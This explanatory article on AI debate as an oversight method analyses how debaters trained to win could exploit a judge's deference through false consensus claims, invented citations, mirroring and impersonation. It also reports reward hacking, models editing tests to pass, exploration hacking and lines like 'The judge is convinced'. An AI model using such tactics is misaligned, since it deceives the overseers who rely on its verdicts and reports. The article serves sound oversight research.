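# Debaters exploiting judge deference in AI debate oversight

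## How AI debate works and what the judge decides

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two AI models argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Its proposers meant it chiefly as a way to train models. The verdict serves as the debaters' reward, and training makes the debaters more likely to repeat whatever won. Whether this produces honest models or merely persuasive ones depends heavily on how judges decide.

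### The supervision problem

Developers train models partly on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems with numerical answers or code with a set of tests. Much useful work cannot be checked this way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many decisions with several plausible options, and some unwritten rules. For instance, the agent might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and build the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished work hard to judge.

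*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines scalable oversight as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. A model trained on feedback learns to produce what its judges reward, which matches what they want only to the extent that they can tell good work from bad.

### The 2018 proposal

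Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested using a second model to find the flaws that a person would miss. Their game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
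5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, advising someone on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objection and reply instead of covering everything that bears on the choice. The proposal assumes that a line chosen by two strong opponents is good evidence about all the lines they could have taken. Similarly, an amateur who watches one game of Go between two professionals can form a fair guess at which of them is better.

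Li and colleagues' research agent shows how far this narrowing can go. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice reports that two thirds of them do. If the claim is in fact false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice has misreported at least one sixth of the total. Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds, and his chance of landing on a misreported one is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or one in four. Ten independent picks would miss every time in only about 6% of cases. The judge then has to assess a paper or two where the original claim covered a whole literature. (If Alice claims a bare majority, 50 papers out of 99, a single error overturns her conclusion and spot checks are useless. Under Li and colleagues' rules Bob may object to a claim that fragile, and Alice loses.)

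Another argument for debate is theoretical and comes from the study of how hard problems are for computers. A single model that presents an answer with a proof can convince a judge limited to quick checks of anything in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. With the same judge, two debaters who play perfectly can settle anything in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is far larger and that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since real judges are people and real debaters do not play perfectly.

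Whether real debates work depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, a debater who makes a false statement gives the opponent a winning reply, so telling the truth is the best strategy for both sides. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether it holds in a given setting. One known obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with the computing power available. The judge's existing beliefs can be another obstacle. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may lose even with a sound refutation. Irving and colleagues list this first among their reasons to worry.

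In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two debaters saw the whole image, committed to rival digits, and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge was right 59.4% of the time on randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% after a debate. But the debaters could not lie about a pixel, so the judge never had to take their word for anything.

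### One debate, from question to verdict

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had large language models (LLMs) debate questions about science-fiction stories in ordinary language. Unlike the judge, the debaters could read the story. When they quoted it, software marked the quotations that exactly matched the text as verified.

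In one of these debates, the question was who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. Both answers described her as Eddie's friend and neighbour who joins him on a hike. Debater A said they prospect for uranium, find nothing and have lunch, while Debater B said Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes. Both debaters opened with verified quotations. A's showed Eddie giving up the search and suggesting sandwiches, and B's showed him explaining how atomic scientists make elements radioactive.

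In the second round, A replied that the explanation comes from a dinner conversation after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. B answered with more of Eddie's explanation. In the last round, B argued that the timing didn't matter because Teena keeps learning throughout the story. The human judge concluded that Eddie explained isotopes at dinner and gave 85% to A's answer, which was correct.

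B's quotations were genuine, and B alone might well have persuaded the judge. A won by pointing to a fact about the story that the judge could check against a verified line. Debate is supposed to produce verdicts like this.

### From verdict to reward

Khan and colleagues did not train their debaters on the verdicts, which would have required turning each verdict into a number. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by asking a model judge for eight independent votes. If six go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

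The debaters are trained with reinforcement learning. A model produces many responses, each response earns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-reward responses become more likely. Kenton and colleagues use self-play, in which one model plays both debaters and learns from both roles, so the opponent improves along with the player. Their judge is a smaller model whose weights stay fixed during training.

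This training loop does not use the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues work on mathematics problems with known answers, but in their debate runs they use those answers only to measure the effects of training. They chose this setup because debate is meant for tasks that have no answer key.

When rewards come from a fallible source, a model can learn to exploit errors in the scoring instead of doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. For example, coding models have edited tests so that their programs always pass. When a judge supplies the reward and the model exploits the judge's errors, researchers call it judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that faulty feedback tends to reward.

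Reinforcement learning is expensive, so many experiments replace it with best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N arguments and a scoring model keeps the one the judge should like most. The research group Arcadia Alignment calculates how strongly this favors arguments the judge likes in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*. If K arguments are ranked by the judge's score from 1 (worst) to K (best), and the best of N random draws with replacement is kept, the argument of rank r is selected with probability (r/K)^N − ((r−1)/K)^N. With a pool of 50, going from one draw to ten raises the top argument's chance of selection from 2% to about 18%, and the top ten arguments then account for about 89% of selections.

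Best-of-N selection applies a lot of optimization pressure for very little money, but it can only promote arguments that the model already writes occasionally, and it treats each question separately. Arcadia Alignment points out that reinforcement learning might instead favour a trick that works on the judge across all questions, which best-of-N experiments cannot detect.

### Consultancy, the case without an opponent

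To find out what the opponent contributes, experimenters need a version of debate without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designing it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the method teaches the model to sound truthful. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer in everyday use is in the same position as the judge in consultancy.

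With human experts and human judges, Michael and colleagues measured 84% accuracy for debate and 74% for consultancy. Just over half of the errors in consultancy came from experts who withheld the relevant evidence from the judge. A transcript from Khan and colleagues gives an example. The judge had to decide why nobody in a town knows a man called Haron Gorka. The true answer is that he is a visitor from another star system, but the consultant was assigned to argue that he was using a false name. The consultant quoted one puzzled resident after another and left out the passage about Gorka's people travelling between the stars. The judge asked directly whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor, but the consultant gave a smooth reply and the judge chose the false-name answer.

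When Khan and colleagues selected experts more strongly for persuasiveness, judges became less accurate in consultancy and more accurate in debate. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a new version of the 2018 pixel experiment, has a similar result for a judge that does not learn. As the agent grew more capable, the judge's accuracy fell under consultancy but stayed level under debate. But debate did no better than consultancy once the judge was trained on the kind of evidence it would face.

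Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, since the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. A harder test compares debate with a judge who answers alone. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate clearly beat the unaided judge when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When everyone had the same information, the advantage was small or absent.

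### Choices of format

"Debate" covers many different games, and four choices matter for what a debater can get away with.

Human and model judges respond differently to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded judges' beliefs about obscure scientific and technological topics before and after a debate. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate but did not improve after consultancy. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

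In the 2018 proposal, the debaters pick their own answers, so no one has to defend a falsehood. Most experiments instead assign the sides, because the experimenters want one true and one false answer in every debate. Only a debater with a free choice can pick the side that the judge seems to prefer. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the model argued for the answer it would have given anyway. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer without an opponent usually convinced the judge. When an opponent was present, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

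In each round, debaters either write simultaneously, without seeing each other's current statement, or take turns, which gives the second speaker the last word. Carro and colleagues chose the simultaneous format because earlier work had found that judges tended to favour the second speaker. The 2024 experiments found no significant difference between the simultaneous and sequential formats, so the effect probably depends on the judge and the task.

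Debaters may defend rival answers, or a proposer may offer one answer that a critic attacks. The second arrangement suits open-ended work, where there is no natural pair of answers. In the training experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the proposer writes a solution, the critic writes a short critique, and in some runs the proposer may reply. The critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is right, and never has to defend an alternative. If debaters choose which answers to defend, both may commit to the same one in advance. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* explains that their reward can then be zero whatever happens next, so neither has any reason to show the judge useful evidence.

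### Training a model or helping a judge

The same debate transcript can help a judge answer a single question or help train the debaters. In the first use, the debaters' weights stay fixed, and the natural measure of success is the judge's accuracy. In the second, training uses the judge's verdicts to update the debaters, and success depends on whether the trained model gives better answers. Irving and colleagues note that a trained model can simply state its answer without an opponent or judge, so the debate may not be needed after training.

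Most of the experiments described so far are one-off, so they show how judges respond to debaters that nobody has trained to win. Kenton and colleagues warned in 2024 that such results are only a proxy for training. They also warned that their debaters had already been trained to be honest, which may have weakened the ones arguing for a false answer. A debater that doesn't exploit a judge's weakness now might learn to after thousands of rewarded attempts.

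The case for debate as a training method therefore rests on an assumption, stated by Buhl and colleagues, that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough across the questions people end up judging. Random mistakes are tolerable because they average out over enough samples. Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with, and *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats them as a weak point of debate. The post adds that trained debaters might steer towards exactly the questions that people get wrong. An honest opponent can object, but exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one, according to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

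In another of Khan and colleagues' debates, the debaters disagreed over which of two characters had spoken a line, and no verified quotation settled it. The honest debater correctly attributed the line to the narrator, but the judge leaned 55% towards the other side, explaining, "I trust their word in that quote really being Paul." If that verdict had been used as a training reward, it would have reinforced a false attribution that the judge accepted on trust. A debater can also win without giving a reason by claiming expertise, claiming that experts agree, or appealing to what the judge already believes.

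## What it means to exploit a judge's deference

A judge defers by accepting a claim because of who supposedly holds it, without assessing the reasons for it. A debater invites deference with phrases like "experts agree" or "as a specialist I can confirm". An argument on the merits instead gives the judge reasons or evidence to weigh without trusting the speaker or any named source.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the biases of model judges with the false claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. An argument on the merits settles the question, because 3.8 is 3.80, and 80 hundredths is more than 11 hundredths. But in one example the false answer comes with a page reference to a textbook that doesn't exist, and in another the judge reads that 90% believe the false answer is better.

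### The three moves

Applied to the same false claim, the three moves might look like this:

- Asserting consensus means saying that a group, such as experts or the public, accepts the conclusion: "Mathematicians agree that 3.11 is the larger number."
- Claiming authority means resting the conclusion on the standing of a particular source, which may be the debater, a named person, an institution or a publication: "As a mathematician, I can confirm that 3.11 is the larger number."
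- Mirroring means choosing a side or wording to match the views the debater thinks the judge holds: "You were right to suspect that 3.11 is the larger number."

Length, speaking order and plain fallacies can also sway a judge, but they don't invite the judge to trust anyone.

An appeal to consensus relies on how many people hold a view, and an appeal to authority relies on their standing. "Experts agree" relies on both, but experiments can separate them. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), the first experiment shows a model unanimous opinions from friends, experts or other language models, which varies the group's standing while keeping the opinions unanimous. The second sets a human expert's opinion against a language model's.

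With mirroring, the trusted person is the judge, who hears their own opinion come back as if it were support. Mirroring can also be invisible. A debater who is free to choose a side might pick the one the judge seems to favour and then argue for it entirely on the merits. A search of the transcript for phrases like "experts agree" would find nothing, and only a comparison across judges with different views would reveal the pattern. (Debaters can also appeal to a judge's values instead of beliefs.)

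### Why deference is often reasonable

A judge who ignored every cue would discard good evidence. Most of what anyone knows about history, science or politics comes from other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a long dispute over what entitles us to believe them. Reductionists, following David Hume, say we need positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, such as a friend's record of accurate reports. Their critics reply that small children could then learn nothing from their parents. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, say we may believe what we hear unless we have reason to doubt it, which seems to permit believing any anonymous blogger.

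A default right to believe speakers would not help the judge of a debate, because the two debaters contradict each other. *Experts*, by the philosopher Goldman (2001), makes this point about experts who disagree and discusses how a novice could reasonably choose between them. It lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests, and their track records.

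A debate gives the judge the arguments directly. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only specialists can check it and exoteric if a novice can. The verified quotations in Khan and colleagues' debates are exoteric, since the judge can see that the story contains those words. When the judge can't check the statements, Goldman allows the judge to infer indirectly that an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves objections unanswered. Quick and smooth answers are a much weaker sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

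The other kinds of evidence are harder to get. The judge may hear about expert agreement or credentials only from the debaters, and in Kenton and colleagues' training runs it had no search tool to check what they said. Interests can be revealing when they differ. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But both debaters are rewarded for winning, so their interests count equally against them. Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence. For example, people who can't predict an eclipse can still check whether someone else's prediction was right. But a juror can't look up an expert witness's record during a trial, and a debate judge is in a similar position.

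Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about how much weight an expert's opinion deserves. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The appeal to expert opinion*, model expert opinion as evidence whose weight depends on the expert's expertise and trustworthiness. Hahn and Hornikx (2016), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, apply a similar analysis to popular opinion, and van Laar accepts that an opinion's popularity can have some value as evidence. Mizrahi, however, argues from studies of expert performance that an expert's judgment does not make a claim significantly more likely to be true. If Mizrahi is right, a judge should give little weight even to an honest report of what an expert thinks.

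A judge who understands an argument has less reason to defer to the authority of the person making it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* compares a famous geologist with a teenage delinquent who makes equally surprising claims about rocks. If each then presents an equally good technical case, and the references check out, the geologist's advantage almost disappears, which Yudkowsky writes as P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument). Experts base their beliefs on the evidence, so someone who has the evidence learns little more from knowing what the experts believe. Yudkowsky adds that a good authority is still more likely to know of any counterevidence, and that the equation applies only to a listener who can follow the argument, because anyone else hears just "impressive noises".

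Debate's proposers hope that an opponent can narrow a dispute to something the judge can follow. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it "extremely unpromising" for a novice without that help to assess the issue directly, and says the alternative is to assess how reliable the people testifying are. Deference cues therefore matter most when the debate fails to produce a point the judge can check.

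### When a cue stops being evidence

Suppose the judge gives debater A an even chance of being right, and A then says that experts agree. Bayes' rule gives the chance that A is right, given the claim:

P(right | claim) = P(claim | right) × P(right) / [P(claim | right) × P(right) + P(claim | wrong) × P(wrong)]

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a debater is right, and debaters claim consensus 80% of the time when they are right and 20% of the time when they are wrong. If the debater claims consensus, the judge should raise that probability to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8, even if the debater has given no reasons.

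Now suppose that training rewards the claim until debaters make it 95% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The same calculation then gives a 50% chance that the debater is right, so the claim should not affect the judge's belief. If it still does, the debater is exploiting the judge's deference.

Exploitation is a matter of degree. Partway through training, the two rates might be 90% and 60%. Their ratio, called the likelihood ratio, would then be 1.5, which would justify the judge moving from 50% to 60%. A judge who still moves to 80% has gone 20 points too far. Over the course of training in this example, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.5 and then to 1. A debater exploits deference when a cue moves the judge further towards the debater's side than the likelihood ratio justifies. The debater need not intend this, since training reinforces any cue that helps it win.

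The judge has to estimate these rates. A person might rely on everyday experience, in which people who cite a consensus are often right. A model judge with fixed weights, like the one in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, can't learn during training that a cue has lost its value.

Goldman uses the same mathematics to show that agreement between experts can be worthless. Suppose expert X is four times as likely to believe a hypothesis if it is true as if it is false. When a second expert, Y, also believes it, the combined likelihood ratio is

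[P(X believes | true) / P(X believes | false)] × [P(Y believes | X believes, true) / P(Y believes | X believes, false)]

If Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, the second factor is 1, and the total stays at 4. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A guru's followers are an extreme case, since they believe whatever the guru believes. Fifty experts can therefore agree and still provide no more evidence than one. A mirroring debater is a non-discriminating reflector of the judge, so its agreement is no evidence for the judge's view if it would have agreed whether or not that view was true.

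In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. His objection matters for how judges should count experts, but it does not affect the consensus example, which stipulates how often right and wrong debaters make the claim.

Even an informative cue can make a judge less accurate if the judge defers to it too readily. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, study models that answer a yes-or-no question and then reconsider after another assistant disagrees. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, b the rate at which the model changes wrong answers, and h the rate at which it changes right ones. Accuracy then changes by (1 − a)b − ah, so reconsidering helps only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). To benefit, a model that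 starts at 90% accuracy must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

The same formula applies to a judge who reaches a provisional verdict and then switches sides whenever the losing debater claims a consensus. Here b is the rate at which debaters make the claim when they are right, and h is the rate when they are wrong. If those rates are 80% and 20%, b/h is 4, so switching helps only if the judge's provisional verdicts are right less than 80% of the time. A judge who is right 90% of the time would fall to 80% by switching, even though the claim is evidence that the debater is right. If debaters make the claim 95% of the time whether they are right or wrong, switching harms any judge who is right more than half the time.

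### Hard cases

A debater who truthfully reports that physicists agree nothing can outrun light is giving the judge a deference cue, because the judge learns who holds the view but not why. This isn't exploitation if debaters generally make such claims only when they are true and the judge gives the claims no more weight than they deserve. But if dishonest debaters claim expert agreement just as often as honest ones, a judge who can't tell them apart learns nothing from the claim. An honest debater then has to argue on the merits to give the judge a good reason to believe them.

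A real consensus can also be mistaken. If a debater reports it accurately and the judge defers to it, the verdict will be wrong. This alone is not exploitation, since evidence that is usually reliable sometimes misleads. With the rates of 80% and 20%, one claim in five comes from a debater who is wrong. It becomes exploitation if debaters learn to seek out questions on which the experts are wrong and cite them there, because the claim is then no longer more likely to come from the debater who is right, but the judge still treats it as if it were.

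An invented citation is a false claim of authority, even when the conclusion it supports is true. Any debater can invent one for either side, so a citation that the judge cannot check deserves very little weight. Kenton and colleagues instruct their judge to accept standard definitions and well-known undergraduate mathematics without proof, but to rule against any solution that cites an advanced outside result without proving it in full. They also warn the judge that the proposer may cite results that do not exist. The proof requirement makes the proposer argue on the merits where the judge would otherwise have to trust the citation, but it also excludes some genuine references.

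Confidence is harder to classify, because "This is definitely correct" names no source but suggests that the speaker knows. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, vary source and confidence separately. They attribute a claim to a domain expert, a reviewer, an automated checker, an earlier model judge or nobody, and change its wording from "definitely" to "might". Both the source and the wording affected the judge, but a note that named a source and asserted nothing had about as little effect as filler text. An experimenter should therefore count a confident tone as a claim of authority only when the debater offers its own standing as a reason, as in "I have worked on this for years and I am certain". Otherwise the tone is a matter of style and should be measured separately. The same applies to jargon, which can make a speaker sound expert without any claim to expertise.

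A debater may also claim that the judge or the opponent already agrees. Kenton and colleagues give an example from training without a critic. The problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. The proposer gave the wrong answer, 128, and added that "Bob can't find flaws", although no Bob was taking part. The judge accepted the answer.

Saying that the opponent agrees is an assertion of consensus, and it could be powerful because a genuine concession would be strong evidence. The opponent gives up reward by conceding. Only an opponent who is present can deny the claim. "The judge is convinced", another phrase from the same experiments, is also an assertion of consensus. It isn't mirroring, because the proposer hasn't adapted to anything the judge thinks. It may work on a model judge more as a planted instruction than as an appeal to trust, so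 experimenters should record it separately.

### The cue-swap test

To find out how strongly a cue pulls on judges, an experimenter can hold the arguments fixed and move the cue from one side to the other. The procedure starts with a finished debate between A and B. In one version, the experimenter adds "Most experts in this field accept my answer" to A's speech. In the other, the same sentence goes into B's speech at the matching point. Different people judge the two versions, or the same model judges them in separate sessions. Then:

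cue effect = (A's win rate with the cue on A − A's win rate with the cue on B) / 2

If A wins 62% of the time with the cue on its own side and 44% with the cue on B's, the difference is 18 points. That difference combines a shift towards A and a shift towards B, so the experimenter halves it to get a cue effect of 9 points. If the cue works equally well for both sides, A would win about 53% of the time without it.

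The swap also cancels out any advantage that A has in both versions, such as better arguments or a better speaking position. These advantages can be large. In the detective-story debates of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, human judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That experiment applied the same half-difference to four rhetorical manipulations, including jargon and extra length, and found a pooled effect of 8.6 points. It estimated the two win rates with a logistic model:

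Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

Here α represents side A's advantage without any manipulation, β is the pull of the manipulation, and σ converts log-odds into a probability.

With only 100 independent judgments of each version, the 95% confidence interval around the 9 points would be wide, running from about 2 to 16.

The extra sentence also makes one speech longer, so the side without the cue should get a neutral sentence of the same length. Tang and Lin avoid this problem in their cleanest comparison by giving an anonymous source and an expert the same two-sentence argument and changing only the description of the source. The choice of wording also affects the result. The detective-story experiment kept only manipulated debates that had already shifted at least one model judge, so its 8.6-point figure applies to selected material, not to average rhetoric.

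To test for mirroring, the experimenter can keep the question fixed and change what the debater knows about the judge's opinion. If the debater switches sides when the opinion changes, it is mirroring.

The cue-swap test measures how far a cue moves judges, but it can't show how far the cue should move them, because that depends on how debaters use it. The win rates of 62% and 44% imply that the cue multiplies a side's odds of winning by about 1.44. If win rates are a rough guide to the judge's confidence, the judge is treating the cue as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.44. If debaters use the cue equally often when right and when wrong, the true ratio is 1 and the whole 9-point effect is unjustified. If they use it 80% of the time when right and 20% when wrong, the true ratio is 4 and the judge is giving the cue too little weight.

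To detect exploitation, an experimenter therefore also needs to use questions with known answers and track how often debaters use the cue when arguing for correct and incorrect answers as training proceeds. No known study of debate training reports these counts for claims of consensus.

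## The argument that training to win rewards appeals to deference

Without such counts, the main reason to expect debaters to learn deference cues is an argument about incentives. It has four premises:

1. Deference cues move the judge's verdict by more than they are worth as evidence.
2. A cue costs a debater less than a better argument.
3. Training finds whatever wins and reinforces it.
4. The opponent cannot cancel the effect.

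The first three premises imply that debaters will use more cues as training goes on. That alone might do no harm, since the judge could be no worse off if both debaters claim expert support. The prediction that verdicts will get worse depends on the fourth premise.

### Premise 1: cues move the judge too far

Brown and colleagues found that cues can change judges' verdicts, but this doesn't mean that judges give cues too much weight. A judge who shifts strongly towards a claim of consensus is reasoning well if debaters make such claims mostly when they are right.

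But the premise can become true even if the judge doesn't overreact to the cue at first. Training can make the cue uninformative, so a judge that responds to it at all will end up overreacting if it adjusts more slowly than the debaters do. To adjust, the judge would have to find out which of its verdicts were wrong, which is hard without an answer key.

A better objection is that capable judges check things for themselves. In debates about code and logic problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that the benefit of debate depended partly on whether judges treated a critic's objection as a prompt to verify the work or as testimony from an authority. More capable models tended to verify. If that trend continues, premise 1 might weaken as judges improve. However, a capable judge can work through code or a logic problem alone, while even a careful judge can't check a claim when the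 decisive facts lie outside the transcript.

### Premise 2: a cue is cheap

Appealing to deference takes less skill and space than making a good argument. "Specialists accept my answer" requires no knowledge of the subject and fits any question. A debater who wants a better argument has to find a new one for each question, and there may not be one for a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues describe the general problem that convincing a model judge to give high rewards is often easier than solving the task correctly.

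Debaters have limited space, though. Carro and colleagues held theirs to 100 words a turn, and a claim of consensus uses up words that could have gone to reasons. A false claim also commits a debater to defending it. In an example from *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), two debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. The exchange continues until one of them makes a claim about the colour of a particular pixel. The judge then inspects that pixel, which would expose a debater who had invented the ear.

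A vague cue avoids most of these commitments. "Experts agree" names nobody, so the opponent has no particular expert to look up. Answering the claim can also take longer than making it. Kovařík and Carey demonstrate a version of this problem in a simplified game called feature debate. In the game, the world is a long list of numbers, or features, and each statement reveals one. The judge hears only a fixed number of statements.

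They then add two features to the question, each of which is unlikely to take its rare value. If the first does, the answer drops to zero, unless the second does too, which restores the original answer. At the start, the added features make no difference to the judge's estimate. But when a dishonest debater reveals that the first feature has its rare value, the estimate falls to zero, and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal the second. If restoring the answer takes k features instead of one, the honest debater needs k turns to answer the dishonest debater's single statement.

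Every statement in that game is true. A debater who can also make things up has an even easier time, because it can invent a consensus in one sentence that its opponent may need several to refute.

### Premise 3: training finds what wins

Debate training rewards a whole speech, not the sentence that swayed the judge. If speeches with a cue win more often than those without one, the algorithm makes the cue more likely, even though nobody has identified it as the cause.

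Training can only reinforce what the model tries, however, and developers have already trained today's models to avoid some kinds of dishonesty. If a debater invents a source in one speech out of a hundred, a batch of ten speeches has less than a 10% chance of including an invented source, but a training run of 100,000 speeches will include about a thousand. A model is also likely to try "experts agree" without encouragement, because the phrase is so common.

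Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training can't reinforce it. Their safety argument therefore calls for exploration guarantees, evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. But they point out that these guarantees are much more useful when developers trust the reward. If the judge defers too readily, more thorough exploration makes the debaters more likely to discover that they can exploit its deference.

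Models have already learned to exploit model judges in training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports that self-play can teach a model to satisfy a judge without making its answers more accurate. When Kenton and colleagues trained a lone proposer against a deliberately weakened judge, the proposer learned to use impersonation and lines such as "The judge is convinced". These results support the premise for judge hacking in general, but they don't establish that debaters would learn to claim expert consensus.

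### A small model of one cue

A simple formula puts the premises together. Call the debater with the correct answer the honest side and the other debater the dishonest side. Each can use one cue or leave it out. The honest side wins with probability

s(m + d·(h − l))

Here s(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The honest side's lead on the merits is m, and the strength of the judge's deference is d. The variable h is 1 if the honest side uses the cue and 0 if it doesn't, and l is defined the same way for the dishonest side.

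With m = 1 and d = 1.5, the honest side's chances of winning are:

| | Dishonest side uses no cue | Dishonest side uses the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest side uses no cue** | 73% | 38% |
| **Honest side uses the cue** | 92% | 73% |

Each side wins more often if it uses the cue, whatever the other side does. Using it raises the dishonest side's chance of winning from 27% to 62% if the honest side leaves it out, and from 8% to 27% if the honest side uses it too. A model in self-play that argues each side half the time gains about 27 percentage points on average from using the cue, whether or not its opponent does.

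To gain as much from argument alone, the dishonest side would have to turn a deficit of 1 on the merits into a lead of 0.5.

A judge with a deference of 1.5 multiplies a side's odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5, when that side uses the cue. With the earlier rates of 80% and 20%, the correct factor is 4, so this judge could be almost perfectly calibrated when training begins. Both sides still have an incentive to use the cue every time, and once they do, it is worthless as evidence.

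Cues reduce accuracy most on close questions. If the honest side leads by 3 on the merits, a cue on the dishonest side alone lowers the honest side's chance of winning from 95% to 82%, so the correct answer still usually wins. If the honest side leads by 0.5, the same cue lowers its chance from 62% to 27%. Such a cue makes the wrong answer more likely to win than the correct one whenever d is greater than m.

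These are incentives, and a real training run might not fully follow them. The formula also assumes that the cue has the same effect whichever side uses it and that a second cue adds nothing.

### Premise 4: the opponent cannot cancel the effect

This premise is too strong as a general claim. An opponent can cancel a cue by using one too or by exposing it as false, so the argument succeeds only where the opponent can't or won't do either.

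When both sides use the cue, the honest side is back at 73%, the same as when neither does. Self-play makes this outcome plausible, because the same model learns both roles. The pixel experiment in *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* is consistent with this, since the judge didn't learn but having an opponent kept its accuracy from falling. But debate barely beat combining the judge's guesses over random selections of pixels, so the opponent seems mostly to have prevented exploitation, without otherwise helping the judge much.

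An honest debater may not be willing to match a false cue. If nobody has ever surveyed the experts on a question, a debater who won't invent a survey wins 38% of the time against one who will. Training then pushes the honest side to invent one too, which brings its win rate back to 73% but teaches the model to make false claims in defence of correct answers. This is bad for developers who hope to use the trained model without an opponent or judge.

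Matching doesn't work against mirroring when the debaters defend different answers, because only one of them can agree with the judge. If they are free to choose their answers, both can take the judge's side, leaving nobody to argue for the other answer.

Suppose the honest side instead uses no cue and shows that its opponent's cue is false, so that the cue counts 0.5 against the opponent rather than helping. The honest side then wins with probability s(1 + 0.5), or 82%, which is higher than if neither side had used a cue. A debater who expected to be exposed every time would leave the false cue out. Kovařík and Carey ignore lies in their analysis because a debater gains nothing by lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test and penalise it. Their judge can check only one feature per debate, but that is enough to deter a lie if the judge checks the disputed claim.

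Exposure has to be reliable, however. If it succeeds with probability q, the dishonest side's chance of winning with the cue is about 0.18q + 0.62(1 − q), compared with 0.27 without it. The cue lowers the dishonest side's chance of winning only when q is above about 80%. Even if exposure meant automatic defeat, q would have to be above 57%.

A debater who speaks last can avoid exposure. If exposure always works when the opponent has a chance to reply, the honest side wins 82% of the time when the false cue comes early and 38% when it comes in the last speech. Randomising the speaking order makes the debate fairer but doesn't remove the problem. If the dishonest side learns to use the cue only when it speaks last, the honest side wins 38% of those debates and 73% of the other half, for an average of about 55%. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order makes a significant difference,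 the debate is probably far from favouring the truth.

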